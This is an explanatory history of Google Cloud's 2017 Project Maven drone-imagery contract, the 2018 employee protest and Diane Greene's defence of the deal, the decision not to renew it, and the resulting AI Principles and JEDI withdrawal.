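# Diane Greene and Google's 2018 decision not to renew its Project Maven contract

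## How Google Cloud took the Pentagon's drone-imagery contract in 2017

In September 2017 Google's cloud-computing division agreed to supply artificial intelligence to Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses machine learning to find objects in drone video. Google did not announce the deal, but its employees found out early in 2018, and about 4,000 signed a petition against it. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran the division, told staff that Google would not seek a new contract to continue the work after the first one expired in March 2019. Google has since returned to military work.

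Greene co-founded the business software company VMware in 1998. Its product lets one computer run several operating systems at once, and she was its chief executive until the board dismissed her in 2008. She became a Google director in January 2012. In November 2015 Google bought her start-up, Bebop, for $380 million and put her in charge of Google Cloud, which rents computing power and storage to other organisations and sells them office software. Her job was to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft, which were well ahead in that market.

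### What Maven did

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created the programme on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. Gregory Allen (2017), a fellow at the Center for a New American Security who studied military AI, wrote that analysts had until then watched screens, counted cars and people, and typed the counts into a spreadsheet or a PowerPoint slide. A team working around the clock got through only a fraction of what one drone's sensors collected, and nobody looked at most of the rest.

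Maven used the standard method for image recognition. People first labelled objects in still images. By December 2017 they had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told The Wire China that the early labellers were military volunteers whose work was inconsistent, and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the images. Engineers then trained a neural network on the labelled images, using clusters of graphics processors that the Pentagon had to build for the purpose. The trained model could detect objects in new video and classify each as one of 38 types. It marked the results on the video for a human analyst to interpret. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran the project from day to day, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times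 as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

Accounts differ on how well the first version worked. Allen, writing within weeks of its deployment in December 2017, reported strong praise from its users. Manson's later account is much less favorable. The model judged each frame separately, so a mark could flicker on and off as it caught an object in one still and missed it in the next, and operators in Somalia soon stopped using it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book by Kraus (2026), adds that the detections were wrong more than half the time, even after the operators had begun to find some use for them. Manson had years of hindsight and hundreds of interviews, so her account is probably more reliable.

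### What Google supplied

Cukor preferred two of Google's research groups to Google Cloud. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor hoped first for DeepMind, the company's London laboratory, which never answered him, and then for Google Brain, where he was also unsuccessful. Google Cloud needed customers. Cukor wanted it to produce algorithms to pick out objects in the video and a map-like display, a kind of Google Earth for war, to show the findings to military users.

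Google's public description was more modest. Conger and Cameron broke the story in March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A company spokesperson told them that Google was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs" for a pilot project to recognise objects in unclassified data, and that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". TensorFlow is a library of machine-learning code, and an API is the interface programmers use to call such code. Since the Pentagon could have downloaded TensorFlow for free, the statement left unclear what the Pentagon was paying for.

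The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) drew on an internal work timeline leaked that May. It reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, visited a Google laboratory in October 2017 and met 50 members of the project team. On 27 October a group from Google Cloud went to Beale Air Force Base, a major hub for drone pilots, to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the software and begin testing it in June 2018. Google's engineers were also working with the military on the user interface. The core technology was to remain "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking" of certain kinds of object, though the team was considering harder problems that the customer had raised. Tracking means linking the same object from one frame to the next, which lets an analyst follow vehicles or people as well as count them.

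The June test date suggests that another supplier made the algorithms that annoyed the operators in Somalia. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms later supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract expired.

Emails that Gizmodo obtained and Quartz summarised also describe a larger plan for a "Google-earth-like" surveillance tool covering an entire city. It would let users click on a building to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles, people and crowds in near real time. This sounds much like the display Cukor had in mind. Google's statement to Gizmodo may have been literally accurate, but readers would not have guessed from it that a team of engineers was building a product around the needs of Air Force analysts.

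The phrase "non-offensive" is harder to judge. Maven's software did not fly aircraft or fire weapons, and Cukor said publicly in the summer of 2017 that AI would not select targets in combat any time soon. But the first paragraphs of Work's memo had tied the programme to a live military campaign, and Allen pointed out that drone footage can also help establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson (2026) writes that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. It is unclear whether anyone told Google this. Manson also found that for several years the word "targeting" did not come up even in the programme's internal discussions. The Pentagon has withheld its Maven records (The Intercept, 2019), so the full purpose of Google's share of the work is still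 not public.

### Why Google Cloud wanted the work

Google had been wary of defence work. According to BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*, it withdrew Schaft, one of several robotics companies it had bought, from a Pentagon competition, and cut some of the satellite company Skybox's defence contracts after acquiring it. But by 2017 Google was building a cloud business, and the Pentagon was becoming a very large customer for cloud services.

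The fullest account of Google's pursuit of Pentagon cloud work is Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly*. Defense Department spending on cloud computing rose 27.8 per cent, to $1.8 billion, in fiscal 2016. In August 2017 the defense secretary, James Mattis, spent half a day on the West Coast with Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who told him how moving to the cloud had affected Google's own AI research. He also met people from Amazon. One current and one retired department official, both speaking anonymously, said Mattis had deep reservations about moving the military's data to a commercial cloud before the trip and came back convinced. Their account of the meeting does not mention Greene, but Defense One reported that she had signalled her interest in winning more federal business.

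The following month the department announced the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, which grew into a plan for a single cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google was badly placed to win it because the supplier would have to handle secret and top-secret data, and Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, had no cloud product for secret material. Maven could improve its position. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues in September 2017 that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" the company's cloud security certification, and called this "priceless". She also described Maven as "directly related" to a memo of 13 September about moving the department to the cloud, which The Intercept took to be a reference to JEDI.

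A senior defence official later described Maven to Defense One in similar terms, as a "pathfinder" for further work between Google and the Pentagon. Black wrote of a five-month race among "AI heavyweights", including Amazon, and Manson says the biggest technology companies all wanted a part in Maven because they saw it as a stepping stone to a large cloud contract.

### The emails of September 2017

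Black's remarks come from emails that the New York Times, The Intercept and Gizmodo obtained in May and June 2018. The emails date from the weeks when Google closed the deal and are mostly about what to tell the public.

Scott Frohman, who worked with Black in defence sales, asked for a publicity plan because the company had none. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, was well known for ImageNet, a huge set of labelled pictures that researchers had used to show how well neural networks could recognise objects. On 24 September she wrote that it was "so exciting" to be close to getting Maven. She favoured good publicity about the Pentagon's use of Google's cloud from a "vanilla cloud technology angle" (storage, networks and security), but wrote that the company should "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

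Li proposed that Google announce the contract without mentioning AI, which was what the Pentagon was buying. Her reasons, in the published passages of her emails, concerned Google's image. She wrote that the story would be "red meat to the media" and that she did not know what would happen if reporters took up the theme that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Google Cloud had spent the year talking about "Democratizing AI", and she and Greene had been discussing "Humanistic AI" for business customers. She wanted to protect that image. When the emails leaked, Li said that she would not work on weaponised AI.

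Black thought Google should disclose the deal before anyone else did. "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" she asked. Google's contract was formally with ECS Federal, a technology contractor in Virginia, not with the Pentagon. The terms ruled out press releases unless both parties agreed, and the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without Google's approval. Black still expected the news to leak, in part because outsiders could request contracting records under the Freedom of Information Act.

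The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) said that the route through ECS obscured the relationship from the public, and it did. However, subcontracting is common in defence procurement and proves little by itself. The approval term matters more, because under it Google could have made the contract public with its partner's consent, and the Pentagon would not do so first.

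Li wrote that the decision about publicity would be Greene's. The Intercept does not list Greene among the people on the thread or quote an answer from her, and no reply of hers is publicly known. Gizmodo's report, in the version TOLOnews carried, describes Google's senior leadership as "enthusiastically supportive" of Maven. That may well include Greene, but it is a reporter's description of a group and does not show what she decided about publicity, if anything. Google did not announce the contract, with or without mention of the AI, and it stayed out of the news until March 2018. Greene may have chosen that, or the question may never have reached her.

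### What the contract was worth

Accounts of the contract's value differ. Greene, defending it to employees in 2018, said it was for "only" $9 million. In September 2017, Black had summarized it as "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months". The larger sum presumably includes payments to ECS and any other partners. No one has publicly reconciled the $15 million with Greene's $9 million. She may have meant a one-year figure, since $15 million over 18 months is $10 million a year, or the amount the Pentagon had committed by then, but both explanations are guesses.

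The fourth figure, $250 million a year, made headlines. It came from Black's next sentence: "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept (2018) reported this as money that Google expected the Maven work to generate, and The Intercept (2019) described a potential "$250 million annual contract". SiliconANGLE (2018) reported the deal's value rising from $15 million to as much as $250 million. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) called the figure a budget, which is closer to Black's wording.

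If $250 million was the Pentagon's planned annual spending on Maven as a whole, Google would have to compete for it with Amazon and other companies. If it was Google's expected revenue, Greene's $9 million gave employees a very misleading idea of what was at stake. The second reading has some support, because Black was a saleswoman writing to colleagues, and in sales a customer's "spend" often means what the customer spends with the seller. When The Intercept asked about the emails, Jane Hynes, a spokesperson for Google Cloud, replied that the company stood by an earlier statement that the AI principles it was drafting ruled out the use of AI in weaponry. She declined to comment further, which left the $250 million unexplained.

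The first reading still looks better. Black's previous sentence had carefully separated the total from Google's part, and this one does not mention Google. Her subject is "the program", and the Pentagon budgets for a programme. Her number also fits what happened to Maven's funding. Allen put the cost of the programme at about $70 million in 2017, the Pentagon allocated another $100 million in the spring of 2018, and it asked Congress for $250 million for fiscal 2021, well after Google had left. On this reading, the $15 million is the only forecast of Google's own income in Black's summary.

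None of these sums was large for Google Cloud, whose 2017 revenue was later put at about $4.1 billion by Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Maven contract, at $10 million a year, was a quarter of one per cent of that. Even $250 million a year would have been only about 6 per cent, if all of it had gone to Google. JEDI, which Google did not bid for, was worth up to $1 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the division's revenue.

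## The employee protest, Greene's defence of the contract and the decision not to renew it

For five months after Google signed the Maven contract, few employees outside the cloud division knew about it. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that several senior engineers who did know were already raising objections with management when, in late February 2018, an employee described the project on the company's internal social network without permission. The news spread through an internal mailing list, and on 6 March Conger and Cameron reported it in Gizmodo. They wrote that some employees were outraged at Google's part in drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised important ethical questions about machine learning.

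Nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of a network, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Gulf Times. Google needed a feature like this to compete for sensitive government work. One person told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature, while another said the engineers only managed to narrow its scope. Current and former employees called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests.

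In March an employee raised Maven at TGIF, the weekly meeting where anyone at Google could question its leaders. She said she had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how to tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. This satisfied few of the protesters. Kowitt writes that the organisers made sure somebody asked about Maven at TGIF every week and kept count of the people who quit over it.

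### The petition, the resignations and the academics' letter

The signatories of the 2018 petition, a letter to Sundar Pichai, wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Pichai cancel the project immediately and that Google publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), they argued that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties, and that the contract would damage its brand and its ability to hire.

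More than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by 4 April, when Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported on it in the New York Times article *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. By 1 June it had more than 4,000 signatures, according to Bloomberg (Bergen, 2018, *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals*). Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000.

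In mid-May, Bergen reported that the petition had almost 4,000 signatures and that Alphabet had 85,000 employees. That is just under 5 per cent, though one employee told him the petition was among the largest in the company's history. Who objected probably mattered more than how many did, because members of Google's AI team, the kind of people the company was trying to hire, told Bergen that working with the Pentagon would hurt recruitment.

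On 14 May Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest over Maven. These were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Many had written down their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. Some believed that people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, and others that Google should do no military work at all. Some also complained that executives had stopped listening, or mentioned unrelated grievances such as Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference. The resignations are therefore an imperfect measure of opposition to Maven itself.

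Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, quit because her work would have enabled later stages of the project. "It was such a betrayal," she told Kowitt.

More than 90 academics released an open letter supporting the protesters (Stanford CIS, *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*). By 1 June it had more than 700 signatures. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had both testified on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, were among those who wrote it. They asked Google to end its work on Maven, to develop no military technology, to keep the personal data it collected out of military use, and to support a treaty banning autonomous weapons. They warned of "a dangerous alliance" between companies holding data on people across the globe and "one country's military" (quoted in Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial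 Pentagon Contract*). The published extracts of the employees' petition were more about Google's own values and reputation.

### Greene's case for the contract

Greene defended Maven to staff soon after the news broke, and in March she defended it again in an interview with Bloomberg News. She said that by mid-May the issue had taken up much of her time for three months.

Greene assured employees that the technology would not operate or fly drones or launch weapons. The petition's signatories repeated this assurance in their letter and replied that it ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses. They wrote that the military, once it had the software, could easily use it to assist with those tasks. Greene called the work "non-offensive" in the March interview, but several people at Google, including AI engineers, told Bergen that they did not accept this either.

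The signatories had the stronger argument in this exchange because some drone operations rely on image analysis to pick out people for missile strikes, as Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) pointed out in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*. Although Greene could describe what Google's software did, she could not promise how officers would use the results.

She also said that the deal was small. She told Bloomberg that Google had won only a "tiny piece" of Maven, without giving a figure, and told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. But leaked emails suggest, and people familiar with the deal told Bergen, that cloud executives hoped Maven would lead to more lucrative defence contracts, so its price was a poor measure of what Google hoped to gain. The size of the contract would presumably not have mattered to anyone who thought the work was wrong.

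Greene said the software might, for example, scan drone footage for landmines and flag them to military personnel, which she called "saving lives kind of things." Hardly anyone objects to finding landmines, but the leaked plans that reporters described dealt with vehicles, people and buildings. One Google engineer who opposed the contract later complained to Manson that people "always say it will save lives" and never really specify how. Kraus thinks this complaint, taken literally, is easy to dispute, because software can spot civilians whom an analyst would miss. But he says the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes.

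Greene rejected the idea that Maven was a turning point. "Google's been working with the government for a long time," she told Bloomberg. Bergen gave some figures for comparison. In 2011 Google bought a facial-recognition start-up, Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, which billed the US government $679,910 that year. In 2012 Google's entire revenue from the US government, excluding military spending on Google advertisements, was less than that. Boston Dynamics, a robot maker, had earned more than $150 million from federal contracts over 13 years before Google bought it in late 2013, and those contracts ended the following year. Later in the interview, Greene said that artificial intelligence, the subject of the protest, was new.

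Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, took roughly the same position. He was content for the military to use Gmail, even though it has AI features, but he had signed a 2015 open letter against using AI in autonomous weapons. He said in May that the company had "a continuum of decisions" to make.

Management gave employees two other arguments that spring. The first was that Google was supplying only open-source software, which the military could use without Google's help. This fits poorly with the claim about saving lives, because if the Pentagon could do the same work alone, Google's contribution saved few lives. The academics had also objected to Google providing its engineering expertise, which the Pentagon could not get by downloading the software. A person who spoke to Bergen said the second argument was that a less scrupulous rival would take the work if Google refused it, and called this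 argument "terrible".

According to The New York Times, Brin thought it better for peace if the world's militaries were intertwined with international organisations like Google than if they worked only with nationalistic defence contractors. This is more interesting than most of Greene's arguments because it gives a reason for Google in particular to do the work. But it depends on Google having some influence over how a military uses its technology, and neither Brin nor Greene is known to have said that the Maven contract gave it any. The contract also tied Google to one military, which was what worried the academics. Many of Google's employees were not American, and Kowitt reports that talk of supporting "our" military was not always welcome among them.

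### The debate of 11 April

On Wednesday 11 April, Greene debated Maven three times in front of staff with Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group and was active in the protest, and Vint Cerf, a Google vice president who had co-designed the internet's basic protocols.

Defense One, whose sources had direct knowledge of the meeting, gives the most detailed account of what Greene said. She called Maven a "proof of concept" but did not explain what concept it was meant to prove. She said Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology, and she reportedly expressed regret that it had signed the contract before they existed. She promised that the principles would be in place before Google committed to any further work on Maven or anything similar. She also repeated that Google would not build weapons for the Pentagon, but did not define "weapons".

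By expressing regret, Greene conceded part of the protesters' case. An employee made the same point to Gizmodo, saying that the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract". The promise, however, did not stop the current work, and it left Google free to renew the contract as long as the principles came first. The phrase "proof of concept" was also hard to reconcile with Greene's claim that the deal was small, since companies usually run a proof of concept because they hope to do more of the same.

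Several employees told Defense One afterwards that they were surprised to learn Google might pursue JEDI, and most seem to have been unimpressed by her presentation. One employee told Gizmodo that management had promised staff an update on the principles within a few weeks, but Google still had no policy by mid-May.

### The announcement of 1 June

Greene announced the decision on Friday 1 June at "Weather Report", a weekly meeting on Google Cloud's business. In *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*, Alba quoted her through a source familiar with the meeting. "We've always said this was an 18-month contract," Greene told staff. She said it would end in March 2019 "and there will be no follow-on to Maven." Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) has the same quotation.

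Neither version of the quotation includes a reason. Three people gave one to Gizmodo, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* reproduces part of Gizmodo's report. In their paraphrased account, Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. She also said that Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively, and that it would publish its AI principles the following week. Google did not immediately respond to questions about this.

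Greene was still discussing the conditions for further work on Maven in April, so something had changed by the time of the meeting, although the quoted words make the ending sound like the natural expiry of a short contract. The reported reason, harm to Google, plausibly explains the change. Nothing in the accounts of the meeting suggests that Greene told staff the protesters were right about drones, or that she thought so. She had promised principles before any decision to do more, and Google ruled out more Maven work a week before it published them.

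Four weeks later, Greene gave a gentler account in an interview with Fortune (2018). She said Google's AI researchers cared deeply about developing principles for the use of their technology, and she compared technology companies to governments writing constitutions.

### What the decision covered

Google let the contract lapse rather than cancelling it. The petition's signatories had asked Pichai to cancel the project immediately, which would have stopped the work by June 2018 at the latest. Greene's announcement meant the work would continue for another nine months. Air Force analysts were due to begin testing the software that June, so the Pentagon could still expect much of what it had ordered. Greene reportedly told employees that the remaining work would be "consistent" with Google's principles and that the technology would not be used as weaponry.

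Not renewing the contract also committed Google to less than cancelling it would have. Google did not have to say that the work was wrong, and declining one follow-on contract set no rule for later Pentagon proposals. Google did not answer the signatories' second demand, for a policy against all warfare technology, until it published its AI principles.

Accounts of the meeting differ on whether Greene ruled out anything besides Maven. Bergen reported that one of the protesters sent a celebratory email that afternoon to the more than 4,000 petition signers, quoting Greene as saying that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". One person familiar with the discussion gave Wakabayashi and Shane a broader version, saying that the company was backing away from its AI work with the military. But several people with knowledge of the decision told The Intercept that Google had not committed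 to forgo other military contracts involving AI.

The email and The Intercept's report can both be right, because Google could decline contracts similar to Maven and still accept other military AI work, depending on what it counted as similar. The New York Times version is harder to reconcile with The Intercept's and relies on a single source, so it was probably a loose summary. A week later, Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would not pursue "certain types of government contracts", which also suggests the narrower reading.

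JEDI raised the obvious question of what counted as "similar". Greene did not discuss it at the meeting, according to people who knew what she had said there, and her division was still pursuing it. Storage and email look quite unlike drone imagery, but Asaro told Bergen that many of Google's cloud services were tied to its AI, and Greene's staff often used that as a selling point. Several employees said on the day of the announcement that they opposed further Pentagon contracts because they expected those contracts to support the same kind of military work.

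### Who decided

Bloomberg attributed the decision to Greene, who announced it. No full account of how Google reached it is public, but it probably needed at least Pichai's approval. The petition was addressed to him, several executives at Google's developer conference in May said privately that they trusted him to make the appropriate decision, and he was already overseeing the principles. Bergen wrote that Google had no greater advocate of working with the government than Greene, so she is unlikely to have begun the move to drop the contract, although by June she may well have concluded that it was doing Google more harm than good.

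The founders' role is less clear. The New York Times reported that Brin had discussed Maven extensively with Pichai and with Larry Page, Google's other founder. Both founders therefore probably had a say, but the report does not show what either wanted in the end.

Pichai later talked about the decision as if it had been his. Kowitt writes that at a conference later in 2018, he said he had listened to the people actually working on AI, and he played down the pressure from employees, saying, "We don't run the company by referendum." He had made a similar remark in October when an interviewer asked whether employees had influenced Google's withdrawal from JEDI. In Business Insider India's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says employee protests against the company's work* (2018), he calls employees' views "an important input" but says the debate within the AI community also mattered.

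Pichai's distinction between protesting employees and AI experts is weaker than he made it sound. Many of Google's top AI researchers feared that Maven was a first step towards using AI in advanced weapons, and members of the AI team told both Greene's division and reporters that Google could lose recruits and its customers' trust over the work. Pichai may be right that he did not base the decision on the number of signatures, but the protest could still have decided the matter through the employees he most needed to keep.

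## Google's AI Principles in use: the end of the Maven contract and the JEDI bid

Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles on Google's blog on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene told staff there would be no follow-on contract for Maven. Most of the text consists of seven broad aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and building in privacy, that few people at Google would have disputed. The limits on military work come near the end, where Pichai listed four kinds of application for which Google would not "design or deploy" AI:

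- technologies likely to cause "overall harm", although Google could accept a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance, if the way it collected or used information broke "internationally accepted norms";
- anything with a purpose contrary to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

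Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, and would look for more of this work. He named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The signers of the 2018 petition had asked Google to promise never to build warfare technology. Google promised much less in its weapons clause, because much of what an army buys has a principal purpose other than hurting people. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher at Oxford, noticed that the words "injury to people" also seemed to leave Google free to work on cyberattacks and on autonomous weapons aimed at buildings, according to Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*.

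The surveillance clause relies on norms that may not exist. Peter Asaro, who had helped write the academics' letter, said that states dispute the norms for espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) wanted Google to say that by norms it meant the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a set of human-rights standards for surveillance, and not just what most governments already do to each other's citizens. Employees told Bloomberg that the AI Principles got a lukewarm reception inside Google.

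### Greene's post of the same day

Greene wrote in a separate post for Google Cloud's customers and partners that Google "will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems". Taken literally, this rules out more than Pichai's clause, since a company can support the use of AI in a weapon without designing or deploying the AI itself. She probably meant only to summarise the new rule, but the difference mattered the following February, when Google explained what it would do for Maven's next supplier.

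Greene described the Maven contract as "low-res object identification using AI" and wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". "Low-res" describes the images, but not which objects the Air Force wanted to find or what might happen to them once they were found. She also did not say whether she meant Google's intent or the Pentagon's.

Greene was more candid about the limits of Google's control. She expected the uses of its cloud and AI to be "overwhelmingly positive", but wrote that Google "can not control all downstream uses of our technology". The petition's signatories had made a similar point in April. In the post, she did not repeat her earlier assurances about drones and weapons or call the work "non-offensive".

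Greene responded to the calls for cancellation by saying she wanted to be "unequivocal that Google Cloud honors its contracts". Google would not seek a follow-on contract, but it would finish the existing work in a way that suited the customer and was "consistent with our AI principles". This makes sense as a message to customers, because a bank thinking of moving its records to Google would not want a supplier that dropped clients when its staff objected to them.

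Abdul Rahim, an arms-control researcher at Amnesty International, argued in *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles* (2018) that if Maven broke the principles, Google had no excuse for not cancelling it immediately, and that if Maven complied with them, the principles must have "fundamental loopholes". Google could have replied that the principles applied only to new contracts, but Greene said that the remaining work would comply with them.

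The next day she wrote to employees about the "trust issue" that had developed over the previous five months. According to a Bloomberg report of 21 June, she admitted that she had not always had accurate information about Maven, and that the contract was worth "a different number" from the $9 million she had told them. Her admission makes it unlikely that she had been quoting only one year's payments. She said she had not corrected the figure sooner because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

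At a dinner in San Francisco on 27 June, Greene said that companies considering a new technology have to talk about its "worst possible use" and "say whether or not that's okay", according to *Google's Diane Greene Says Tech Companies Need to Set Boundaries* (Kowitt, 2018). This is more demanding than Pichai's text, which focused on a technology's principal purpose and likely use. For Maven, it would have meant asking whether Google was content for an officer to use its software to find someone to kill. In March, Greene had talked about landmines, which must be close to the best possible use. She said only that companies should take a position on the worst case, not that a bad enough one should rule a technology out.

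### How far Maven caused the principles

Bloomberg reported that Google drew up its AI Principles to quell concern over Maven, but Google's own accounts give an earlier start. Frey (2020), a director at Google Cloud, wrote in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* that the company began developing them in mid-2017. Greene wrote in her June post that Google saw the need for principles "at the start of considering the contract". Yet in April she had reportedly regretted that Google signed without any principles in place.

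These accounts can all be true. According to Aileen Black, the race for Maven had lasted five months by September 2017, so Google began considering the contract at about the time Frey gives. It could have started drafting principles then, signed the contract before they were ready, and finished them under pressure the following spring. That would reflect poorly on Google, because it would have taken the contract knowing it had no agreed rule for such work. The early date also rests on statements Google's managers made after the protest, when they had reason to present the principles as more than a concession.

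The protest probably affected what the principles contained more than whether Google adopted any. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had proposed similar principles in 2016 without mentioning the military, and Google would likely have published some eventually. The weapons clause and the paragraph about continuing military work were almost certainly responses to Maven, though the passages on bias, privacy and scientific excellence have no obvious connection to it. A committee of nine employees drafted the text, according to an internal email seen by Reuters reporter Paresh Dave.

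### Whether the principles would have barred Maven

Google said on 7 June that it would not have bid for Maven if the principles had already existed. An unnamed Google official told Dave this was because the work came too close to weaponry, even though it focused on non-offensive tasks.

The text is less clear than the official was. The software's immediate purpose was to label objects in video. A label might help an officer choose a target, but an analyst and a commander would still stand between the label and any strike, so a lawyer could argue that the software does not "directly" facilitate injury. But the clause also covers a technology's "implementation", which presumably includes what the customer does with it, and the Pentagon had set up Maven for a live military campaign. Asaro thought Google should have rejected Maven because of its links to drone surveillance and potentially to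 targeted killing, but he conceded in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that this depended on interpretation.

A less noticed part of the principles counts more strongly against Maven. For technologies with several uses, Google promised to consider how easily someone could adapt them to a harmful use, and whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools or "developing custom solutions". Google's engineers were building software to meet the needs of Air Force analysts, which was custom work for a customer that carries out air strikes. But Google had promised only to consider these factors, and it could weigh them against the lives Greene hoped the software would save.

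The principles gave Google grounds to refuse Maven but did not require it to. Google's leaders interpreted them strictly in June 2018, when the protest was still fresh. Other leaders could have interpreted the same words more loosely, and Google eventually dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Who applied the rules

In December 2018 Google described how it was interpreting the principles. A "responsible innovation team" made the first assessment of a project, senior experts from across Alphabet advised on it, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Google had carried out more than 100 reviews in six months. It said that most of the projects complied, but that it had modified some and was holding back a general-purpose facial-recognition service.

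Google Cloud also had two committees of its own, one to review products and one to review proposed deals involving custom AI before they were signed. Frey wrote that the reviewers built up a kind of "case law". She had tried to write a checklist but could not, because each decision depended on the technology, the data and the use together.

In October 2020 the committee for deals, made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against helping a financial firm decide whom to lend money to, because the system might repeat past discrimination. Google Cloud had thought credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2021).

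The decisions Google publicised in these accounts were civilian. Frey argued that Google did not need to be open about every case, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly its reviewers judged Pentagon work. The reviews have had some effect on military work, since Google left a $100 million contest for drone-swarm technology in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

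Enforcing the principles after a sale was harder. Pichai reserved the right to block applications that broke them, but the official who spoke to Dave acknowledged that Google could not track every use of its tools, some of which anyone could download for free and use in private.

### Maven on Google's servers

In late February 2019, shortly before the Maven contract was due to expire, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, emailed staff to confirm that Google would not renew it. He said another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform" for some of it. Google would supply "basic compute service" (rented processing power) and none of its AI products. Walker said Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier. The Intercept, which obtained the email, noted that he did not explain how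 Google would be paid or which parts of Maven would run on its machines. A Google spokesperson would only repeat what Walker had written.

The arrangement is consistent with the wording of Pichai's rules, which cover AI that Google designs or deploys. Rented processing power is among the most general-purpose products Google sells. The arrangement is also consistent with Greene's promise of no follow-on contract, though perhaps only because another company had received the follow-on.

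Greene's statement that Google would not support the use of AI for weaponised systems is hard to reconcile with the JEDI bid, because Google was offering to supply some of the computers on which the military could run neural networks. If Google's own image recognition came too close to weaponry, so does another company's image recognition running on Google's servers.

Google could still defend the distinction. Its engineers would no longer be improving software for the military, and the academics had objected to Google lending the Pentagon its expertise. The new supplier could also have rented processors from Amazon or Microsoft, so Google's part made little difference to what Maven could do. But the arrangement fails the standard set by the petition's signatories, who had denied that Google could outsource its moral responsibility.

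### The JEDI withdrawal

On Monday 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google announced that it would not compete for JEDI. It said it "couldn't be assured" the contract would align with the AI Principles, and that parts of the work fell outside its government certifications. It also criticised the Pentagon for choosing a single supplier, and said it would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it" if several companies could have taken part. *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*, a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review, contains the fullest version of the statement.

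Black, by then head of Google's US government business, gave the same reasons to Federal News Network (2018) and said that the decision was unrelated to Maven. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because the principles she cited would probably have had no weapons clause without the Maven protest.

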